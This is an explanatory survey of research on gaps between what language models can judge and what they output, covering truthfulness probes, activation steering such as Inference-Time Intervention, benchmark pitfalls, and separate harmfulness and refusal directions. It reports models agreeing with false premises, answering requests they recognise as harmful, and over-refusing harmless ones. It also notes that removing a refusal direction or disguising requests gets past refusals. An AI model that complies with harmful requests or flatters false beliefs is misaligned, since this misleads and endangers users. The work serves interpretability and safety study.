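# Using a language model's own latent recognition to correct its behavior

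## Knowing-doing gaps and three ways to close them

When asked directly, a language model often gives a better judgment than the one its ordinary answers are based on. For example, it may classify a request as harmful and then fulfil it, or label a claim false and then repeat it. A model's knowing-doing gap is the difference between what we can read from it or learn by asking it and what its ordinary output reflects. "Knowing" here means that some test gets the right judgment out of the model, and implies nothing about whether the model has a mind.

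Someone who asks how far to live from 5G towers to avoid radiation falsely assumes that 5G emits harmful radiation. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, collected questions of this kind from chat logs and social media, had GPT-4 write more on the same patterns, and tested fifteen models on them. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, chose correctly 81.8% of the time when the researchers presented the underlying claims as multiple-choice items (true, false, don't know). When false claims were the premises of ordinary questions, it accepted and built on them in 57% of its answers. OpenAI's o1, the best of the fifteen, did so in 25.8%.

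Ignorance must account for some of this, since Llama got almost one item in five wrong. The two percentages also come from different sets of items, so they do not show that the model had judged any particular claim correctly before repeating it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports a tighter check, in which two models saw a false claim beside its correction for each of 6,914 test items and had to choose the true one. Both chose the correction more than 98% of the time, and more than 95% of the time even on items where they had given in to the claim in the first turn of a conversation. This is an easy test, but a lack of knowledge does not explain why models that pass it so regularly give in during conversation.

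Newer models still have the gap. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same false statements presented in a direct question ("Is the following statement true?"), a student's request for study resources, and a professor's request for papers. Across five languages, 65.3% of the answers to the student and the professor contained at least some pushback, and typically fewer than half of those said outright that the statement was wrong. The models pushed back less on these requests than on the direct question. The difference varied considerably between models and was smallest in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family.

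### Measuring the gap

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) first measured the gap carefully in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and in *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) credit them with the name "generation-discrimination gap". The OpenAI team trained one model both to write summaries and to judge whether a summary has flaws, so a difference between the two skills could not come from comparing different models. The model writes two answers to the same question. Generation quality is the average quality of one answer, and discrimination quality is the average quality of the answer the model rates as less likely to be flawed. If the chosen answer is better on average than a random one, the model's judgment contains information that the model did not use when writing. In head-to-head comparisons with a fresh answer, the chosen answer wins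 50% of the time if the judge is useless and 75% if the judge is perfect. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap on every task except those the model could not do at all.

When the model was also asked to name the flaw, its written critiques of summaries lagged behind its yes-or-no judgments, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. So the model could mark some answers as bad without being able to write down what was wrong with them.

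A gap of this kind need not be a defect, because checking is usually easier than producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) calls it the "generation-verification gap" and gives the example that a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" Comparisons are more informative when they keep the fact the same and vary only the form of the question. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested 25 facts this way on Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. When a question assumed a falsehood, such as how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, the model failed to correct the error for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the same falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model answered wrongly for only one to four facts, depending on the wording. The study is tiny, but because both prompts covered the same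 facts, the difference is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the facts.

Tests of what a model knows and what it does both need safeguards. A model that answers "false" to everything would score perfectly on a list of false claims, so Guo and colleagues added a true counterpart for each one, asked both "Is this true?" and "Is this false?", and shuffled the options. Measuring what the model does depends on what counts as correcting a claim, since an answer can pass a grader's check for pushback without convincing most readers that the claim is false. In a trial with 300 crowdworkers, *Pushback in a Haystack* found that English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after reading a hedged correction, and 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation.

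### Reading and pushing activations

Researchers can study a model's judgment by asking it questions or by looking inside it. A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute an update and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and the model uses its final state to compute the probability of each possible next token. Activations are the numbers at any point in this process. Within each layer, small units called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

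A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful. It usually multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on examples it has not seen. They often report its quality as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.98 does not mean 98% correct answers, so subtracting a model's hit rate from it gives a number with no clear meaning. Li and colleagues measured a 40% difference in accuracy between probes and written answers in LLaMA-7B. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a near-perfect probe for medical emergencies in a model whose written answers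 flagged 45% of them, or 73% on a refined reading.

A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations that goes with some property. The common recipe is the difference in means: collect activations on two contrasting groups of inputs, average each group, and subtract. In the notation of Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, who uses 200 pairs of prompts for each direction, this is

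*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻),

where *a*ᵢ⁺ and *a*ᵢ⁻ are the activations on the two prompts of pair *i*. If activations had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (4, 1) while false ones averaged (2, 5), the direction from false to true would be (2, −4). Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model generates, replacing *a* with *a* + α*d* at each new token and leaving the weights alone. The multiplier α is the steering strength. One can also remove a direction, by subtracting from each activation whatever part of it lies along *d*.

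An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Davide and Collovà trained a probe that separated true from false with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction during generation recovered none of the suppressed correct answers. Pandey reports a case where the model does use the signal. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a few attention heads respond to false statements. Silencing them raised the rate at which the model agreed with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements moved only from 69% to 70%.

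### Three routes from judgment to output

Steering is the most direct route. It needs no retraining, Li and colleagues found usable directions with a few hundred labelled examples, and anyone who runs the model can adjust α. But it needs access to the activations, which customers of a closed model do not have. Unless it is switched on case by case, it also applies to every prompt, including the many where the ordinary answer was fine.

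Another way to close the gap is to have the model state its judgment in text and then make the answer depend on it. Guo and colleagues tried a simple version called Self-Alert, in which the model first classifies whether a question contains misinformation and, if it finds any, gets a warning in its instructions before answering. GPT-4 improved by 13.4%, though across models most answers still fell in the two lowest of five grades. The model can also review a finished answer, which is called intrinsic self-correction when there is no outside feedback. Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the final answer. A judgment can appear there unprompted, but the answer may not follow it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims when the question presupposed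 them strongly. The study's manual analysis of 240 answers that supported a false claim found expressions of uncertainty in 57% of the reasoning texts. The lag that Saunders and colleagues saw in written critiques also limits this approach, which can use only judgments that the model can put into words.

The remaining way is to train the model so that its answers reflect its judgment without help at run time. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person, another model or an automatic check grades them, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Tulu 3, a retrained Llama-3.1 whose training data included false-premise questions, detected and corrected hidden falsehoods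 over 12% more often than the model it was built from. The retraining also changed much else, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from those questions. Training can also target the model's reasoning, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a safety specification (written rules on which requests to answer, refuse or handle with care) and reason over it before answering.

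### Keeping score

Whichever method is used, its evaluation should follow Basu and colleagues in separately counting corrections, which are wrong answers that the intervention makes right, and disruptions, which are right answers that it makes wrong. Reporting only corrections would leave out any damage the intervention does. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 users each ask a question. In 60 cases the question rests on a false claim, which the model should challenge, and in the other 40 it is sound and needs only an answer. Without intervention, the model challenges 30 of the 60 and wrongly objects to 2 of the 40. We then steer the model along a direction that is supposed to mean "this claim is false" and run all 100 questions again.

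| | False claims challenged (of 60) | Corrections | Disruptions | False alarms (of 40) | Right in total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 | – | – | 2 | 68 |
| Chosen direction | 37 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 69 |
| Random direction | 31 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 68 |

Steering corrected 12 of the 30 missed false claims, but the model stopped challenging 5 others that it used to challenge, so the net gain on false claims is 7. If steering were equally likely to correct or disrupt an answer, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 5 would occur about one time in seven (this is the exact McNemar test, common in these studies). The model also objects to six more sound questions than before, so its total number of correct responses rises from 68 to 69. Whether that is progress depends on how harmful it is to miss a false claim compared with objecting needlessly.

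The bottom row shows the random-direction control, which applies the same intervention with a random vector of equal size. A large enough intervention in any direction will change some answers, and some of those will become correct by chance. The random vector corrects 6 answers, so only about half of the chosen direction's 12 corrections can count as evidence that it has the meaning we gave it.

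In their own small steering experiment, Davide and Collovà took 25 prompts where Minerva-7B had repeated a planted falsehood and removed the direction belonging to the false word, such as "France" in the London question, to reduce its influence on the answer. Blinded human raters counted 11 corrections and 3 answers made worse. Removing a random direction corrected none, and neither did removing the direction of the true word, although that changed 12 of the 25 outputs. These are good controls, but the method required someone to know in advance which word was false. Every prompt was also already a failure, so the experiment could not test whether the intervention disrupts correct answers.

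Samples made only of failures, or only of false or harmful prompts, hide false alarms for the same reason. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by adding a parallel set of questions built on true claims, where a method that contradicts everything would do badly. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of premises degrades a model's answers to ordinary questions. In safety work, the main measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. A model can bring this rate to zero by refusing everything, so it should be read alongside the over-refusal rate, which measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

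## Steering LLaMA toward truthful answers

Li and colleagues developed Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) to close the gap they had measured between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of written answers in LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. ITI shifts the model's activations toward the "true" side while the model writes. Later papers on truthfulness steering still use it as a baseline.

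The directions and the main results come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories such as superstitions, conspiracies and weather. *TruthfulQA* (2021) describes it as a test for imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that models learn because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, LLaMA-7B answers that you will have seven years of bad luck. To keep the test hard, the benchmark's creators dropped questions that a target model consistently answered correctly. The best model they tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

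### Choosing heads and pushing them

Each TruthfulQA question comes with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers. Li and colleagues turned these into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. They then trained one probe for each of the model's 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), using four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for validation. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, on the 18th head in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. A single probe trained on all the heads' outputs together reached 84.4%.

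They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy, kept the top K and left the others alone. Each of these heads needs a direction θ of length 1 and a measure of scale σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. For θ they settled on the difference in means, taken from false answers to true ones. At every new token, ITI adds α standard deviations along θ to the output of each chosen head:

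*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + Σₕ *Q*ₗʰ ( Att(*P*ₗʰ *x*ₗ) + α σₗʰ θₗʰ ).

Here *x*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*. The matrix *P*ₗʰ maps it into the smaller space where head *h* operates, Att is the head's attention step, and *Q*ₗʰ maps the result back into the stream. For heads outside the top K, θ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary computation.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers (heads in LLaMA-7B output 128), which average (0.2, 0.2) on false answers and (0.5, 0.6) on true ones. The difference is (0.3, 0.4), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives θ = (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 0.4 and α is 15, ITI adds 15 × 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), so an output of (0.3, 0.5) becomes (3.9, 5.3).

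The push in this example is twelve times as long as the distance between the two averages, and real pushes are also large. Since σ measures the spread of true and false answers together, the averages of two groups of similar size can be at most about two standard deviations apart. With α at 15, ITI therefore shifts each chosen head's activation by at least seven times the distance between the average false and true answers. Even so, LLaMA-7B's behavior barely changed when Li and colleagues shifted the same heads' activations by 20 standard deviations in random directions.

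ITI needs almost no extra computation when the model runs. The vector it adds is the same at every token, so developers can build it into the constants that each layer already adds. Li and colleagues tuned K and α on 81 questions, a tenth of the benchmark, and chose K = 48 heads and α = 15.

### Results on LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Vicuna

The main score on TruthfulQA is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Informativeness is included because "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model that gave only that answer would be perfectly truthful. Li and colleagues graded answers with two versions of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, one for truth and one for informativeness. *TruthfulQA* reports that the truth judge agreed with human judgments on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen. In the comparison below, each method could use 5% of the questions, and all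 figures are percentages.

| LLaMA-7B | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting + ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

ITI raised the combined score by 13 points. Few-shot prompting, which only puts sample questions with good answers before the new question, raised it by 19. Adding ITI to the few-shot prompt raised the score by another 1.9 points. That gain may be noise, since five repeat runs of ITI in a slightly different set-up had a standard deviation of about 5 points. ITI alone changed almost nothing on the multiple-choice version, which counts a question as correct if the model assigns the highest probability to the true reference answer.

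The combined score also favors methods that make a model say less, because it multiplies two averages instead of counting the answers that are both true and informative. With ITI, 49.1% of LLaMA-7B's answers were true, and dividing the combined score by that figure implies that about 89% were informative. If the remaining 11% were all noncommittal and therefore counted as true, only 38% of the answers were both true and informative. The same worst case without ITI gives 28%, so the real gain could be nearer 10 points than 13.

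Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other teams had trained to follow instructions, gained more, with Alpaca rising from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. These are combined scores, although the paper's abstract describes Alpaca's as truthfulness. Alpaca's score for truth alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. These results are not comparable with the table because the tests used half of the questions to find the directions and the other half to evaluate them, then swapped the halves. Vicuna had the largest side effects. Its informativeness fell from 93% to about 84%, and its average error in predicting ordinary web text, measured as cross-entropy, rose from 2.63 to 3.36.

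Li and colleagues also printed LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI. Across the 132 questions in the categories on advertising, confusable people, places and other names, conspiracies, subjective questions, superstitions and weather, ITI corrected 41 answers and disrupted 7. Some of these corrections are weak. Asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the model originally answered that he killed him. With ITI, it answered that the two were not contemporaries, which is false but listed as true. Another listed correction is the single word "Jennifer". The researchers graded answers by hand, without knowing which version had produced them, and found that the automatic judge slightly overrated truthfulness but did not favor either version.

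### Probing directions and steering directions

Li and colleagues found that the difference in means worked much better as θ than the probe's weights, even though those weights mark the direction that best separates true from false. With the best α for each, the difference in means raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%. A random direction reached 31.2%, so the effect depends on which direction is used.

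Their explanation is that when activations vary widely along some axis for reasons unrelated to truth, a good classifier tilts its dividing line to avoid that noise. The tilt improves classification, but the probe's direction no longer points from the false answers to the true ones. In their toy example with two elongated clouds of points, the best line classifies 82.5% of the points correctly, but a line at right angles to it still classifies 70.5% correctly, so the clouds also differ along a direction that the classifier doesn't use.

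Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a continuous family of directions,

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation and gives a good classifier, and a very large λ gives back the plain difference in means. They compared directions at equal side effect, meaning an equal change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral text. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 for truthfulness and for sentiment. On truthfulness, though, they shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. A sweep over ten layers gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 cases.

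An accurate probe is therefore not enough to identify the direction to steer along, and in some later cases steering fails completely even though the probe is perfectly accurate.

### Truthfulness against helpfulness

As α grows, the combined score first rises and then falls. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often at higher α. The standard TruthfulQA prompt tells the model to give this reply unless it is completely certain, and includes an example in which the reply answers a question about the square root of a banana. ITI may therefore work partly by making the model more likely to choose a reply the prompt already offers. Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to users, who may differ in how they weigh false answers against uninformative ones.

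Sadeghi and Becker studied this trade-off by steering models toward "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. They sorted the models' errors by how stable they were. When a model gave varying wrong answers to the same question, steering increased the share of errors that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. When it kept repeating the same wrong answer, the increases were 5, 4 and 2 points. In a third group, the model's main answer was wrong but at least one of five further attempts was right, so the model could sometimes produce the fact. Steering corrected only 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These percentages are rough because the group has only 33 to 71 questions per model, but there is no sign that steering retrieves the missing fact. Steering also increased abstentions by 7, 3 and 1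 points on questions that the models had answered correctly.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that constant steering like ITI's can spoil answers that were already right. Because false answers can rarely be predicted from the question alone, its method monitors the text during generation and intervenes only when an answer seems to be going wrong.

Steering too strongly can also erase the gain. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) steered Gemma-3-27B to report what a document says even when it contradicts the model's training. Faithful answers rose from 76% to 93% of 100 test cases, but in a finer sweep of steering strengths on a smaller test set, the gain disappeared at about twice the best strength.

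### How large was the gap?

Li and colleagues claim a 40% gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy in LLaMA-7B, but they don't give the two figures behind it. Their best probe's accuracy of 83.3% is more than 50 points above every baseline score they report.

The two kinds of accuracy also start from different chance levels. A probe makes a yes-or-no judgment. About 56% of the reference answers are false (4.1 of every 7.3), so a probe that labelled everything false would be right 56% of the time. In multiple choice, the model has to rank one true answer above four or five false ones, and guessing succeeds 17–20% of the time. Free-form answers have no chance level. One way to adjust is to measure how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score each accuracy covers. The best probe covers about 62% of that distance and LLaMA-7B's 25.7% in multiple choice covers 7–11%, so a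 gap of more than 40 points remains.

Other differences may still inflate the gap between the probe's score and the score for written answers. The probe learned from thousands of labelled TruthfulQA answers, while LLaMA-7B had no such training. TruthfulQA also uses questions selected because a model got them wrong, which lowers the score for written answers but has no obvious effect on the probe's. The probe may also partly detect features that merely accompany truth in its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes for truth fail after changes as simple as negating a sentence.

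*Inside-Out* (2025) makes a fairer comparison. It scores a probe and several methods that use only the model's outputs on how well each ranks right answers above wrong ones. One output method asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "true" as the score. The probe did better in all twelve combinations of three models and four types of fact. The average difference was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, so the gap in one model is a poor guide to the gap in another.

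### Other questions and newer models

Li and colleagues applied the heads, directions and settings from TruthfulQA unchanged to three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects). These gains are small but suggest that the directions capture more than features peculiar to TruthfulQA. The Natural Questions result is weaker than it looks, because each question paired the true answer with one false answer that GPT-4 had written to sound plausible. Guessing would therefore score 50%, and ITI moved LLaMA-7B from just below that to just above it.

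ITI has had mixed results on newer models. *REAL* (2025) ran it on seven models and scored them on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions with one true answer. The table lists the models in order of their accuracy without steering.

| Model | No steering (%) | ITI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 |
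| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 |

ITI helped the three weakest models and hurt the four strongest, especially the two from Alibaba's Qwen family. A better choice of α might have avoided some of the damage, and *REAL* proposes a competing way of choosing where to intervene, so its comparison may not show ITI at its best. Still, when a model makes fewer mistakes, a constant shift in its activations has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

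More refined methods do better. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) used ideas from control theory to raise Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17%, while more than 96% of its answers stayed informative. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports gains on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B from 81 questions, with little change in a short test of general ability. On multiple-choice questions, *LinEAS* (2025) improved results by at most about 5% with one true answer per question and 7% with several.

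Truth directions seem to still work after further training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) steered the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B with a truth direction from its base model. On a test set of true and false statements about cities, the effect was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for a direction from the instruction-following version itself.

Less is known about how these methods would behave in a product. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) held each steering method at one fixed setting, as a deployed system would, and found that the usual tests overestimate the methods' reliability. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering against answers that contradict a supplied text left fluency and benchmark scores intact. Steering against needless refusals looked safe on ordinary harmful requests, but it consistently made the models easier to trick into harmful answers,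 which a test of general ability would not have detected.

### TruthfulQA as a test

Much of this evidence comes from one benchmark, which *TruthfulQA* describes as intended only for the zero-shot setting, where a model sees no sample questions. ITI, the few-shot prompt and the fine-tuning baseline all use sample questions, so each may capture what TruthfulQA answers tend to look like as well as truthfulness in general.

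In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier trained only on surface features separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.715 over 790 pairs. After cleaning, which left 476 pairs, the AUROC fell to 0.528, close to guessing. A probe trained on the original pairs, or a steering direction derived from them, can pick up the same surface cues.

A related flaw is that several false multiple-choice options are often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker can pick the odd one out without knowing the answer. This does not explain Li and colleagues' results, because they scored each answer separately and the shortcut requires seeing all the options. After the researcher Alex Turner raised the problem, the benchmark's makers replaced the options with a choice between one true and one false answer. They also dropped outdated questions, and *DISCO* (2025) counts 791 in the revised set.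 In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the makers report very similar scores on the old and new versions and conclude that past results are probably valid. They also note that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of truthfulness, and that the most capable models now often score highest, whereas the largest models did worst in 2021.

Newer models may have been trained on the test. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found 47% of the test's items online and reports that such exposure tends to inflate accuracy. Li and colleagues believed that LLaMA's training data did not include the test, citing the model's poor baseline score.

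The models used as judges have also changed. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) uses versions of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 models. Other papers grade with Llama-2 or GPT-5 mini, so a combined score from 2026 is not directly comparable with the 43.5% from 2023.

### Steering against prompting

Few-shot prompting beat ITI in Li and colleagues' table. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering far more broadly, though not for truthfulness. It tested how well each method could make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions, one concept at a time. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is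 zero if any of them is zero. For prompting, a language model wrote a suitable instruction for each concept. Each steering method used the best of 14 strengths for each concept, chosen on separate instructions.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. For prompting, they asked a judge model to detect it. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
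|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means and the probe detected concepts slightly better than prompting but steered far worse. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while the score for difference in means stayed at 0.24. Only ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, came close to prompting at steering, and only on the smaller model. With all the steering methods, the models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased, much as LLaMA-7B became less helpful at high α.

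Newer work has narrowed the difference. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* chose its features badly. With better selection and labelling, they bring sparse autoencoders close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Prompting is still ahead, since LoRA's score of 0.615 in the original comparison was below that of prompting.

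*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and trains simple models to imitate how an instruction in the prompt shifts a model's activations. It found that a prompt pushes some tokens much harder than others, which a constant vector like ITI's cannot do. Once the strength varied by token, steering compared favorably with prompting on AxBench. Prompting still worked better on IFEval, a test with more complex instructions, because a push along a single direction could not represent all of an instruction's requirements.

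## Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Unlike false answers, harmful answers can often be predicted from the request, because they usually respond to harmful requests. A developer could check each request before the model writes anything and intervene only when needed. This requires a signal inside the model that tracks harm.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models still answer some of them and refuse some harmless ones that sound dangerous. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal. When they removed it, models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. Other researchers often took this direction to represent harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so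 a model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it.

### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software wraps the user's message in a template that ends with a few fixed markers, which close the user's turn and open the model's. In Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B, Zhao and colleagues examined the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, where the markers end. Although the markers add no information about the request, leaving them out reduced the share of harmful requests refused from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the refusal seems to form only while the model processes the markers.

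Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so only their mistakes can show whether activations track harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless requests, then checked which average the mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones, so the activations there grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also tested several neighboring tokens, but only activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

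The same comparison gives each request a harmfulness score,

*s* = cos(*h*, μ_harmful) − cos(*h*, μ_harmless),

where *h* is the activation at the end of the instruction, the two μ are the centers, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Zhao and colleagues average *s* over all layers and call the result the model's belief about harm, though it only measures which group of examples a request resembles more. In a sample from Llama-2, harmless requests that the model had refused scored clearly negative, so the refusals were probably reactions to wording. Many accepted harmful requests scored positive, but some did not. No method that relies on this signal can catch the ones that did not.

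Both directions are differences in mean activations, as in ITI. The harmfulness direction is the mean for harmful instructions minus the mean for harmless ones, taken at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the mean for refused requests minus the mean for accepted ones, taken at the end of the prompt. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. By comparison, new requests that the model refused have an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those it accepted average −0.14.

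Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of them at the best layer, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusal rates alone therefore cannot show whether adding a direction made the model treat the request as harmful or only made it produce a refusal.

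### The reply-inversion test

To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two lead to opposite answers. They put a harmless request, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", into a prompt saying that the user wants to do this, and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The right answer is "No", which is also the kind of word that begins a refusal. The answer should change to "Certainly" if a direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, but remain "No" if the direction only encourages refusal words.

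For harmless requests in Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers to "Certainly", the correct answer for a harmful request, while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", the opposite of what we would expect if that direction represented harmfulness. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction left them unchanged.

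Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect otherwise. This fits their view that refusal forms late, but it means the test varies where they intervened as well as which direction they used. They also had to reword the question for some models because those models sometimes ignored it and answered the request.

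In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in newer models from five families, but not at every depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closest around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28.

Harmfulness may also be several signals. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for each category of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the reply-inversion test on requests from this category, subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction changed every answer to "No". Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed 32% of answers to "No", and subtracting the average direction over all categories changed 52%. A detector built from one mix of harms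 may therefore miss other kinds of harm.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. They compute the two centers from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, average the score over all layers, and classify a request as harmful if the average is positive. The model computes the activations anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of requests each detector classified correctly, among those the chat model had handled wrongly.

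| Chat model | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 84.4 | 100.0 | 45.5 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 50.0 | 78.5 | 37.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 50.0 | 91.6 | 59.4 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better in five of the six comparisons. On harmful requests disguised to get past the model's refusals, it did better in six of nine comparisons, worse in two, and tied in one. Its accuracy on these requests ranged from 41.6% to 100%. Retraining the models to accept harmful requests hardly changed its score on such requests, so the harmfulness signal can remain after a model stops refusing them.

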